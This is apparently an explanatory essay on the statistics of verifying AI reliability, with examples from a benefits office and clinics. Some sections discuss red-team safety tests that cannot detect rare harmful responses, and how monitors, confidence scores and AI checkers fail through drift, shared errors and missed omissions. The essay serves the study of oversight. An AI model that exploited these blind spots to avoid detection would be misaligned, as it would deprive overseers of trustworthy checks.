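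If the true rate is p and errors are independent, the chance of finding none in n checks is (1 − p)^n. At a true rate of 1%, 299 checks would come out clean about 5% of the time. Statisticians often take 5% as the point where luck becomes a poor explanation, so they solve

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This p is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. It is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand popularised this "rule of three" in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues urged surgeons to remember it when reading about operations with no complications. A surgeon whose last 30 patients all did well can rule out only complication rates above about 10%.

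| Claim: error rate below | Checks needed with no errors | Checks needed with one error allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 |
| 0.001% (1 in 100,000) | about 299,600 | about 474,400 |

The last row applies to the rate that Pieces Technologies advertised for its hospital summaries. At five minutes a summary, one person would need more than 12 years of full-time work to check the number of summaries in that row.

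If 20 vendors whose software gets 1% of fields wrong each took the 299-field test, about one would pass, so a 95% bound doesn't mean that the claim has a 95% chance of being true. Mandap, Hipolito and colleagues (2026), in *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening*, add that testers must fix the number of checks before they see any results, since otherwise they could stop when the results look good. The checkers also have to recognise errors. If they overlook one in five, the office needs 373 clean checks instead of 299 to support a claim of 1%.

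As with acceptance sampling, requiring a sample with no errors can reject good systems. Software with a true error rate of 0.1%, a tenth of a 1% limit, would still fail the 299-field test about one time in four. It would fail only about one time in twelve if the test checked 473 fields and allowed one error, so a vendor with good software should be willing to pay for the larger sample.

### A clean result that didn't repeat

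In *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026), a small language model read long streams of events. Each event rearranged five items, and ordinary software applied the rearrangements in order. A stream counted as a pass only if the model read all 43,687 events correctly. The model passed all 299 streams, which was just enough to claim a pass rate above 99%, so a single failure would have left that claim unsupported.

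Lee then ran the same system on a fresh machine with 299 new streams, and it passed 298. That result supports a claimed success rate of only 98.4%. In the failed stream, the model misread the 278th event, which left the order of the items wrong at all 43,410 positions from there to the end. For a third test, Lee set the number of streams at 473 so that one failure would be acceptable, and the system failed one.

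The failed test doesn't show that the system had got worse. Across the three tests, the system failed two of 1,071 streams, or 0.19%, and at that rate it would fail at least one of 299 streams about 43% of the time. Lee reports all three results, but a company could easily publish only the tests its system passed. A system with a true failure rate of 1% has a 14% chance of passing the 299-stream test at least once in three attempts.

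### Clean results in safety tests

Before releasing a model, AI companies send it prompts designed to provoke harmful responses, a practice called red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often such a test would find nothing at various true rates of harmful responses:

| Prompts in the test | True rate 1% | True rate 0.1% | True rate 0.01% |
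|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 8.1% | 77.9% | 97.5% |
| 520 | 0.5% | 59.4% | 94.9% |
| 2,100 | 0.0% | 12.2% | 81.1% |
| 5,000 | 0.0% | 0.7% | 60.7% |

AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. A model that responds harmfully to one prompt in 1,000 would therefore get through all 520 without a harmful response more often than not. The largest of the eight test suites that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts.

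Kaur doesn't conclude that these tests are worthless. A test can provide good evidence about common failures but almost none about rare ones. Suppose a company says its new model has half the harm rate of the old one. If the old rate was 1%, a clean result on 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely with the new rate as with the old, which is strong evidence for the company's claim. If the old rate was 0.1%, a clean result is only 1.3 times as likely.

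Comparing the error rates of two versions takes more testing than setting an upper limit on the rate of one. Testers need about 3,700 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, whereas 299 error-free responses are enough to support a claim that one version's rate is below 1%.

These calculations also apply only to inputs like those in the test. Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite with 9,089 real user queries, and found that prompts within the suites resembled each other about three times as closely as they resembled the real queries. The suites may resemble real attacks more closely, but Kaur had no collection of real attacks to check this. A benefits office can largely avoid this problem by testing on a sample of its own incoming documents.

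### When errors come in clusters

The table of required checks assumes that errors are independent, but they often cluster within documents. Suppose the true error rate is 0.1% and staff check 3,000 fields. If errors are independent, staff will find none about 5% of the time. If the fields come from 300 documents with ten fields each, and each document is either entirely right or entirely wrong, the 3,000 fields amount to only 300 independent checks, and staff will find no errors 74% of the time.

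Most clustering is less extreme. Survey statisticians measure its effect with the design effect,

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where m is the number of fields checked per document and ρ measures how alike the results within a document are. If the fields are no more alike than fields from different documents, ρ is 0, and if they are always all right or all wrong, ρ is 1. With ten fields per document and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.9. The office would then need about 5,690 clean fields, not 2,995, to support a claim of 0.1%. If it checked all 40 fields of each application, the design effect would be 4.9 and it would need about 14,700. As Kaur notes, the formula is only an approximation when testers find no errors at all, and a statistical model of the clusters gives a better bound.

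Checking whole applications may still take less work, because those 14,700 fields come from only 367 applications, whereas checking one field per application would mean opening 2,995.

Repeated answers to one prompt can cluster in the same way. Kaur discusses the published safety results for Claude 2, an older Anthropic model. Testers sampled five responses to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts (1.2%) had produced a response worse than a fixed refusal. The rate per response would better describe what users receive, but readers can't calculate it because the report doesn't include the number of harmful responses among the 1,640.

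### Failure rates too low to test

Engineers knew that testing had limits long before language models existed. Butler and Finelli's 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considers a control system with a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. One copy would run for more than a million years on average before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take about 114 years on average.

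Butler and Finelli also asked whether engineers could fix the faults they find and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to 0.08% over six bug fixes. If the trend had continued, engineers would have had to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would have taken about 340,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, similarly concluded that engineers often cannot meet the most demanding requirements, and even more often cannot demonstrate that they have met them. In a later article, they recall writing the paper in response to a requirement of less than one failure in a billion hours for some safety-critical systems.

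According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, but recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for a system that gets inputs rarely but can process them quickly in a test. If it receives one input a month and can handle ten a second, testers could reach the one-in-a-billion target in about 16 days. Software that reads documents is somewhat similar, since it can process years of stored payslips quickly. But somebody has to know the right answers, and Butler and Finelli warn that judging an answer often takes longer than producing it. To show an error rate below one in a billion fields, staff would have to check three billion fields. At ten seconds each, that is more than 4,000 years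 of full-time work for one person.

Testers can avoid this labour by generating documents whose correct answers they already know. Lee's third test covered more than 20 million events in 54 minutes and cost $0.63, because software had generated the events and could check the answers. But artificial documents may be much easier than real ones. When Lee adapted a larger model to read 500 real comments from software projects, the model found the right value in only 68.8% of cases, while guessing common values was right in 61.0%.

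### Estimating rare failures without brute force

Some researchers try to estimate the chance of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more likely steps. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be the end of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applies this idea to the chance that a model produces one particular unlikely word. The method starts with many examples of the model's activations, the internal numbers from which it calculates its next word. It keeps the examples that come closest to producing the target word, makes varied copies of them and repeats the process. The estimate is the product of the fractions kept in each round.

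Parulekar and Liu tested the method on tiny models with one, two or four layers, for events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The method depends on the varied copies being realistic, and they could only approximate the true distribution of activations. One older method treats parts of the activations as independent and tends to overestimate rare events. Other older methods search for input text that triggers the failure, but they often find none and return an estimate of zero, which someone could mistake for proof of safety.

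This would also be hard to apply to payslips. The researchers had a single target word, but a wage can be misread in thousands of ways, and whether a number is wrong depends on what is printed on the page.

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to calculate a lower bound on the probability that a model responds harmfully to one fixed prompt. The method searches the tree of possible responses, concentrating on branches that look likely to become harmful. A model assigns a probability to each word it might write next, so the probability of a whole response is the product of its words' probabilities. Adding up the probabilities of the harmful responses found gives a total that can't exceed the true probability of harm, even if the search misses many others, provided that a classifier or a person correctly judges which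 responses are harmful. This bound could disprove a claim that harm occurs less than once in a million responses, but it couldn't prove one.

Another approach divides a rare failure into stages and tests each one separately. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous task with several milestones. Suppose the task has four milestones and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure sends the agent back to the start, these results support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, they support that claim for only ten attempts.

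The calculation assumes that success at a milestone is never more likely in real use than in the test, whatever happened earlier. Testing can't confirm this assumption, which also matters for document systems. Suppose a wrong payment requires the software to misread a payslip and a reviewer to miss the mistake, and each happens 1% of the time. If the two failures are independent, both will happen on about one payslip in 10,000. But if they happen on the same 1% of payslips, because those are blurred, the rate is one in 100.

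### Why the rate may change

Even a well-supported error rate describes the past. The documents and the correct answers can change after the test, which statisticians call drift. Solozobov (2026), in *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, distinguishes three kinds, which a benefits office might meet in these forms:

| What changes | Example | Can the office see it without knowing the right answers? |
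|---|---|---|
| The inputs | A large employer redesigns its payslips | Yes |
| The correct answer for the same input | A new rule excludes overtime from countable income | No |
| How common each answer is | Layoffs bring in more applicants with no wages | Partly |

Software can compare incoming documents with older ones and warn staff if they look different. Solozobov tested this kind of monitor on about 590,000 card transactions, with artificial changes added. The monitor detected every change that affected the inputs, but missed changes that affected only which transactions were fraudulent.

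A change in the inputs may also be harmless. Cao (2026), in *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring*, took a model that predicted people's incomes in California with a 17.1% error rate and applied it elsewhere. The populations of Washington, DC, and South Dakota differed from California's by similar amounts, but the error rate fell to 14.9% in DC and rose to 27.8% in South Dakota. An office that raises an alarm whenever its documents look unusual could therefore raise a false one.

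To know whether errors have increased, the office needs correct answers, which may arrive late. A bank may learn that a card payment was fraudulent only when the customer complains weeks later. Solozobov calls this delay the blind period. Suppose the benefits office accepts 36 million fields a year without review and its error rate rises from 0.1% to 1%. If it relies on complaints and the first ones take 60 days to arrive, about 53,000 extra errors will have entered the record by then. Unlike the bank, though, the office can get a correct answer the same day by paying someone to read the payslip.

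The software can change as well. Many organisations use a model that runs on another company's computers, and that company may update it without telling them. Pan and colleagues recommend recording every change to the model, its instructions and its tools, and retesting whatever the change affects. An office can watch for unannounced updates by running the same few hundred documents through the model every day and looking for an unusual number of changed answers. Staff don't need to do any new checking unless the answers change.

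Frequent updates limit how low an error rate an office can demonstrate. If the vendor releases a new version every month and staff check 300 fields a month, the best they can show for any version is an error rate below about 1%. Pooling a year of checks would give a tighter bound on the average across versions, but the latest version could be much worse.

### Looking at the results every week

The obvious way to watch for drift is to check a new sample each week and raise an alarm if the error rate is significantly above the limit. With an ordinary test, each week brings up to a 5% chance of a false alarm. For K independent weekly samples, Mandap and colleagues give the chance of at least one as

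1 − (1 − 0.05)^K

which is 46% after 12 weeks and 93% after a year. Staff who keep investigating problems that don't exist will probably start to ignore the alarm.

Adding each week's results to a growing total makes false alarms build up more slowly, because successive tests share data, but an office that keeps testing will eventually get one even if the error rate stays at the limit. The 5% false-alarm rate of an ordinary test applies when the data are tested once, at a time chosen in advance.

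### A monitor based on betting

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, use a method that allows people to look after every item. Imagine a gambler who starts with $1 and bets that the error rate is above the tolerated rate. After each audited item, the monitor multiplies the gambler's money by

1 + λ(z − α)

where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct item, α is the tolerated rate, and λ sets the size of the bet. With α = 1% and λ = 5, each error multiplies the score by 5.95 and each correct item multiplies it by 0.95. The monitor raises the alarm when the score reaches 20.

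Two errors in the first 13 items trigger it, as do three in the first 48 or four in the first 84. With two errors and 11 correct items, the score is 5.95² × 0.95^11, or about 20.1.

False alarms are rare because the bet is fair at best. If the true error rate is exactly 1%, the average multiplier is

0.01 × 5.95 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 1

and at any lower rate it is below 1. So the gambler can't expect to make money, whatever moment they choose to stop. If the score had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, a gambler could stop there and have more than 0.05 × $20 = $1 on average, which is impossible in a fair game. The chance of a false alarm therefore stays at or below 5%, even if staff look after every item for years.

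If the true rate rises to 5%, the bets start to pay. The logarithm of the score then grows on average by

0.05 × ln 5.95 + 0.95 × ln 0.95 ≈ 0.0404

per item. The logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, so the alarm takes roughly 75 audited items. The average wait is somewhat longer than this, because the score can cross 20 only on an error and usually overshoots. Smaller rates need more patience: detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.5% takes about ten times as many items, even with a well-chosen bet.

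The time needed to audit 75 items depends on an organisation's volume and audit rate. An office that accepts 100,000 fields a day and audits 1% of them reaches 75 in under two hours of normal work. A clinic that drafts 20 letters a day and audits two needs more than seven working weeks. Cao proves that a monitor that schedules audits using only earlier audit results can't avoid this extra wait for the next checked item. Letting unusual documents trigger more audits can shorten the wait, but a harmless change may then trigger checks of nearly every document.

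The figure of 75 also assumes that the score is at 1 when the error rate rises. After 500 audited items at an error rate of 0.5%, the score will typically be far below one in a million, and the alarm would then take about 600 items to sound. One remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. Resetting makes false alarms more likely, so the alarm level has to rise. Cao shows that the chance of a false alarm within m items is then at most m divided by the alarm level. To keep that chance to at most 5% over 3,000 audited items, the office would set the alarm at 60,000. A rise in the error rate to 5% would then take roughly 270 items to detect, less than half the 600 needed without resets.

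The audit also has to pick its items separately. If staff check all 40 fields of an application one after another, a single blurred photograph can cause two errors in a row and set off the alarm, even though the overall error rate is still 1%. The guarantee holds only if each item has at most a 1% chance of error given everything seen so far, and after one error on a blurred page, the chance of error in the next field is much higher.

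### Accuracy and consistency

Average accuracy can improve while a system remains unpredictable from one run to the next. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools. Each model attempted each of 165 general research tasks and 26 customer service tasks five times. The paper divides reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to small changes in the task, predictability of failures, and safety, meaning how bad the failures are.

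Suppose two systems each read 80% of payslips correctly. One reads the same 80 out of 100 correctly on every run and always fails on the other 20. The other has an 80% chance of reading any payslip correctly on each run. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. The first system scores 1, because p is either 1 or 0 for each payslip. The second scores 0.36 and has a 33% chance of reading a given payslip correctly five times in a row.

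Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially but overall reliability improved only slightly. All the models often failed tasks they had completed on another run, and smaller models were frequently at least as consistent as larger ones. Rewording the instructions without changing their meaning also changed many models' results. However, newer models broke the rules of the customer service tasks less often.

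The study covers only two sets of tasks, with one way of setting up the agent for each. Its newest models, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, already have successors. Copying a wage from a payslip is also simpler than the tasks in the study, so the results may vary less from one run to the next. An office can check this by running a few hundred of its own documents through the software five times each. If the answers differ, the software could still misread a payslip that it read correctly in the test when the family applies again next year.

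## Whether a system can tell which of its outputs are wrong

Sending doubtful cases to people works only if wrong outputs tend to get lower confidence scores than right ones, so it matters what the scores are based on.

### Four signals and the errors they miss

Developers build confidence scores mainly from four signals. They can prompt the model to rate its own answer, usually from 0 to 100. They can use token probabilities, which the model assigns to each piece of text as it writes the answer. They can run the model several times and count how often the answers agree. They can also use ordinary software to search the document for the value the model gave. All four can miss a mistake because they depend on the same model or the same text as the answer.

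| Signal | An error it can miss |
|---|---|
| Stated confidence | The model takes a smudged 3 for an 8 and rates its answer 95 out of 100 |
| Token probabilities | Scanning software has already turned the 3 into an 8, and the model copies the 8 |
| Agreement between runs | The model picks pay after tax instead of pay before tax on every run |
| Location in the source | The amount is on the payslip, but it is the total for the year so far |

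A search wouldn't catch the scanning error either if it used the same faulty text.

Kumar (2026), in *Beyond Logprobs*, compared three of these signals on invoice fields extracted by GPT-4o, about 26% of which were wrong. A randomly chosen correct field would score higher than a randomly chosen wrong one about 69% of the time with stated confidence, 71% with average token probability and 74% with agreement over five runs. Chance would give 50%. With the acceptance threshold halfway up the scale, nearly every field passed, whichever signal was used.

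Kumar argues that the model often can't detect what went wrong, because the fault lies in the document or the scan. A scoring model trained only on evidence from the scanning software, such as how clearly it had read the characters, ranked a correct field above an incorrect one 90% of the time. Comparing this result with average token probability is unfair, because an average can hide one doubtful digit in a long account number. When Kumar trained a scoring model on several statistics about token probabilities, including the lowest probability in the answer, which would reveal such a digit, it reached 88%. The test had only 267 fields, so the difference between the two scoring models could easily be chance.

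Better signals can greatly reduce review. In *Perception, Layout, and Validation* (2026), Jin, Wang and colleagues at the Singapore bank OCBC tested two models on invoices and advertising order forms. With errors limited to 10% of accepted fields, they could accept between 0.1% and 7.0% of fields using the models' own confidence signals. They then added checks on whether the value was legible, whether it obeyed simple rules, whether a second model agreed and whether it was in the usual place for that field. The share of fields accepted rose to between 49% and 72%. The position check could catch a yearly total that the model had mistaken for monthly pay. However, it relies on earlier documents with a similar layout, so a redesigned payslip would get a low score until the office using it had collected some examples.

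Agreement between runs can be especially misleading for a model that rarely changes its answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analyses tests in which OpenAI models answered each graduate-level science question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini changed its answers more often but was slightly more accurate. In a smaller test, Claude Opus 4.7 was also more consistent than Claude Sonnet 4.6 but less accurate. Reading a wage is much easier than answering these questions, so an office should expect fewer confident errors, but it still shouldn't assume that a more consistent model is more accurate.

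### The add-one rule

An office also has to turn its scores into a promise about errors. Gurram tested this in detail on 800 receipts, where a Claude model got only 49.0% of 13,859 fields right. The study combined five signals: the model's stated confidence, agreement over three runs, whether software could find the value on the receipt, whether the nearby text supported it, and how many places it matched. A receipt may contain the number 2 in eight places, so finding a 2 somewhere is weak evidence. Gurram therefore divided the strength of a match by the number of places it occurred.

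With a tolerated rate α of 10%, the usual method takes a calibration set and chooses the lowest threshold at which

(1 + errors among accepted fields) / (1 + accepted fields) ≤ α

Adding one to both the error count and the number of accepted fields treats the next field as if the system will accept it and get it wrong. This keeps the office from trusting a very small sample. Even with no errors, the office needs at least nine accepted fields to meet an error limit of 10%, and 999 to meet a limit of 0.1%.

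Suppose the office has a calibration set of 40 fields:

| Threshold | Fields accepted | Errors | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 8 | 0 | 1/9 = 11.1% |
| 0.90 | 15 | 0 | 1/16 = 6.3% |
| 0.80 | 24 | 1 | 2/25 = 8.0% |
| 0.70 | 30 | 3 | 4/31 = 12.9% |
| 0.60 | 40 | 7 | 8/41 = 19.5% |

The rule chooses 0.80. Without the added ones, the office would have chosen 0.70, because three errors in 30 is exactly 10%.

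According to Gurram, the rule keeps the error rate at or below 10% on average if new fields are interchangeable with those in the calibration set. That average is taken over many possible calibration sets, so an office, which has only one, may still have an error rate above 10%.

### Three ways the rule fails

Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring errors on the other. On an earlier batch of 6,901 fields, the rule's error rate averaged 10.5% and exceeded the 10% limit in half of the splits. One cause was clustering, which left the calibration set with only about half the independent evidence expected for its size. When Gurram divided the fields into many small groups and set a threshold for each, the average error rate rose to 12.2%, and 78% of splits exceeded the limit.

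A worse failure came when Gurram trained a flexible statistical model to combine the signals into one score, then chose the threshold on the same fields. Such a model partly fits the quirks of its training receipts, so its scores look more accurate on them than on new ones. The system accepted 41.6% of fields, but 12.7% of those were wrong, and the error rate exceeded 10% in 95% of the splits. Training the score on half of the calibration receipts and choosing the threshold on the other half lowered the error rate to 9.2% and the share of fields accepted to 26.6%. Reusing the data is an easy mistake to overlook because it does little harm with a simple formula for combining the signals, and the trouble may start only when someone replaces the formula with a more powerful model.

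Tied scores caused the third failure. In one batch, a software fault had set the signal for supporting text to zero on every field. The remaining signals were coarse, so thousands of fields shared only 257 scores. A threshold has to accept or reject all fields with the same score together. The smallest group the system could accept had 245 fields, and 11.4% of them were wrong, so no threshold could meet a strict 10% limit. When Gurram removed the same signal from the earlier batch, coverage under a strict guarantee fell from 3.0% to 0.1%. Tied scores waste reviewers' time but don't let extra errors through.

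### The price of a stronger guarantee

An office that wants more than a good average can use Learn-then-Test. For each candidate threshold, the office calculates how often a system with a true error rate of exactly 10% would do at least as well on the calibration set as its own system did. It can use the threshold only if that would be rare.

For example, suppose the system accepts 100 calibration fields and five are wrong. If the true error rate were 10%, five or fewer errors would occur about 6% of the time, so an office that tested only this threshold could be 90% confident that the true rate was lower. If it tested 15 thresholds, one of them might have passed by luck. A simple correction divides the 10% risk of a mistake by 15, which allows only two errors in 100 fields, whereas the add-one rule would have allowed nine. In the 40-field example, no threshold would pass, because even zero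 errors in 15 fields would occur 21% of the time at a true rate of 10%.

Gurram used a more complicated correction and compared several guarantees on the full set of receipts:

| What the guarantee promises | Fields accepted | Error rate among them | Splits over 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 10% errors on average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| A 90% chance of at most 10% errors, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
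| The same, adjusted for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| A 90% chance that the average error rate per receipt is at most 10%, if receipts are independent | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Under the strongest guarantee, an office with documents like these would send 94% of its fields to people. The stronger guarantee explains only part of the drop from 31.8% to 17.1%, because Gurram also switched from the trained scoring model to the simple formula. With the simple formula, the guarantee about the average allowed 21.2%.

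Only the per-receipt guarantee has assumptions that fit the data, because fields on the same receipt are not independent. But it is barely usable, since it accepted nothing in 19 of the 40 splits.

The error rate among accepted fields was probably lower than these figures. Three people independently rechecked 149 fields that the practical version of the system had accepted and found two errors (1.3%), though the true rate could plausibly be as high as 4.8%. Gurram attributes the difference to overly harsh automatic grading, since 21% of the receipt fields it marked wrong were correct. Correcting for that would only lower a measured rate of about 10% to about 8%, so the wrongly marked fields may have been concentrated among the accepted ones.

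The results come from one author, who works at Zasti AI. The strict guarantees gave useful coverage mainly on one hard set of receipts read by one model. With two other models on the same receipts, coverage under the strict guarantees was 0.5% or less. The guarantee about the average held for both, but with coverage of only about 15% to 17% of fields, partly because their stated confidence was less informative. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, used only 13 different confidence values. The models in the main tests also worked from text extracted by other software, so these results may not hold for systems that read the image directly.

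### A valid guarantee that usually fails when issued

Learn-then-Test and similar methods sometimes find no acceptable threshold, in which case people review everything. A 90% guarantee counts these cases as successes, because a system that accepts nothing lets no errors through. Balaji (2026), in *Certified by Abstention*, shows that this can make the guarantee misleading. If a method has at most a 10% chance of failing overall but finds a threshold only half the time, up to 20% of the thresholds it finds could be wrong. If it finds one 10% of the time or less, all of them could be wrong and the guarantee would still hold.

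Balaji simulated cases in which the true error rate was known. In one, the system was wrong 22% of the time, the limit was 11%, and there were 78 calibration items. The method issued a threshold for only 0.4% of calibration sets, and 69% of those thresholds allowed error rates above the limit. If 1,000 offices tried this, about four would get a threshold and about three of those would exceed the limit, but the overall failure rate would be about 0.3%, far below the permitted 10%.

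These failures were usually small. In simulations with enough failures to measure, the error rate typically exceeded the limit by 4% to 12% of the limit, so an office with a limit of 11% might really have an error rate of 12%. When the scores were good and the limit was less strict, the method issued thresholds 56% of the time, and only 0.3% of those thresholds were wrong. An office can protect itself by using simulations to estimate how often the method would issue a threshold at all, before paying anyone to label a calibration set.

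A larger calibration set also helps, but strict limits need a very large one. Balaji calculates that with 20 candidate thresholds, guaranteeing an error rate of at most 10% with 90% confidence requires at least 51 accepted calibration items with no errors. The same formula gives about 5,300 items for a limit of 0.1%.

When an office's work changes, a threshold calibrated on the old work no longer guarantees that errors stay within the limit. Balaji applied thresholds set on school maths problems to other kinds of question, using seven small models and several confidence signals. The error rate exceeded the limit in 40 of the 45 cases where the new task was harder than the limit allowed for, and in none of the 27 where it was easier. The accepted answers were typically almost as likely to be wrong as the rest, so the confidence scores no longer did much to separate right answers from wrong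 ones.

### A second AI as the checker

Another way to find errors is to have a second model check the work, since the record of a failed run often contains evidence of the error. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, used an AI model to study 95 failed runs in which several AI agents worked together. In 72% of them, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, and in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it.

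A checker is most useful if it makes different mistakes from the system it checks. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, both will accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula,

share accepted by both = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

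where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of false claims that each model accepts, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.3, both models accept about 2.5% of false claims, five times as many as with independent errors.

Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models and found an average correlation of 0.25 between the errors in their answers. In tests that used the models' internal activations instead of their written answers, choosing two models from different developers lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted only fell from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose slightly. The accuracy of the individual models mattered as much as how different they were.

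Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without knowing the right answers. An office could ask two models whether a payslip shows more than $1,500, and separately whether it shows $1,500 or less. If both models answer yes to both questions, they have both got the same question wrong. The test can't catch an error if both models give the same wrong answer consistently across the two questions.

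When two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. In Ding's test, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the same wrong answer to ten of the 14 science questions they both got wrong, nearly twice as many as expected by chance. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

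A larger panel of models doesn't solve the problem. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) had nine models from seven families judge how pairs of sentences were related. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so by the same adjustment used for clustered fields, the panel was equivalent to 9/(1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. Unanimous answers from nine independent judges of the same accuracy would have been right more than 99.9% of the time. Kohli took the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, and some of the sentences were ambiguous, so a few of the shared errors may be reasonable readings.

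On the Colombian law questions, a vote among 15 models was right 84.3% of the time, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often chose a different answer. In *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, Chen (2026) gave 330 maths problems to 67 models, and all of them failed on the same 17. That is 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the share predicted from the correlations between pairs of models.

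Using one model to catch another's errors may become harder as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, as did models from the same developer. A different type of checker may not help much. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared ordinary language models with a model built specifically for judging, and the language models also made nearly all of the errors that the specialized model made confidently.

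A different model usually checks output better than another run of the same model. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports that on reasoning problems, wrong answers from independently trained models tend to differ, while repeated runs of one model tend to repeat the same mistake. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and text that a Claude model had written. Two reviews by the Claude model found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by the Claude model and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer, since two reviews by GPT-5.4 did about as well as the mixed pair. A cheaper model from another developer did no better than the Claude model reviewing its own work.

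When two models disagree about a payslip, there is good reason to send it to staff, but their agreement is much weaker evidence that the answer is right.

### Missing information

AI checkers have particular trouble noticing what an output leaves out. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), by the same team that counted errors in AI scribes' notes, used 500 pairs of clinical notes. Each pair had a sound note and a copy with one error. The error was a missing fact in 298 copies and an addition or change in the other 202. AI judges of eight different designs compared each note with the transcript of the consultation.

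When the flawed copy of a note had something added or changed, the judges scored it lower than the sound copy 79% to 94% of the time. When it was missing a fact, they did so only 50% to 63% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. A clinic's task is harder because it has no sound copy to compare with. The judges that gave yes-or-no verdicts and were told to look for missing information flagged about 40% of the notes with an omission, but also 32% of the sound ones.

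Fox and colleagues suggest that a judge can check an invented sentence against the transcript, but an omission leaves no sentence to check. The same could happen in a benefits office. If an applicant sends payslips from two jobs and the system records only one job, every figure in the record matches a document, so a checker that only looks for support for each figure will miss the omission.

Most of the obvious remedies failed. Asking a judge for a score instead of a verdict, or asking it eight times and combining the answers, made little difference. One judge, which the researchers' company used in its product, was instructed that "omissions are NOT errors". Deleting that line didn't help, but telling the judge to report omissions raised its detection rate from 16.4% to 25.6%. With that instruction, the judge also flagged 12.1% of sound notes.

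The best of the original scoring designs caught 8.3% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6.5% of sound notes. The researchers got better results by having one model list the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, and another check whether each fact was in the note. This caught 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of sound notes. A single prompt with the same two steps caught 36.9% and wrongly flagged 6.2%. That prompt, written by an automatic prompt-writing program, worked well only when the model had room to reason at length before answering.

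Suppose a clinic has 1,000 notes, 200 of which leave out something important. At these rates, the single prompt would flag about 74 of the 200 and miss the other 126. It would also flag about 50 of the 800 sound notes. The rates also depend on the notes. When Fox and colleagues moved to notes from commercial scribes, none of the thresholds they had set on the test pairs carried over.

Both methods did badly when a fact missing from one part of the note appeared in another, such as a penicillin allergy left out of the allergy list but mentioned in the patient's history.

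## Whether human reviewers catch the errors that reach them

When software can't detect whether it has read a payslip correctly, a benefits office has to rely on a person who can. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out a problem with this arrangement in factory control rooms. Companies automate a process because a machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to watch the machine for mistakes. Research on vigilance had found that even highly motivated people start to miss things after about half an hour of watching a display that rarely changes. Operators also lose skills they no longer use, so they are out of practice when the machine fails and they must take over.

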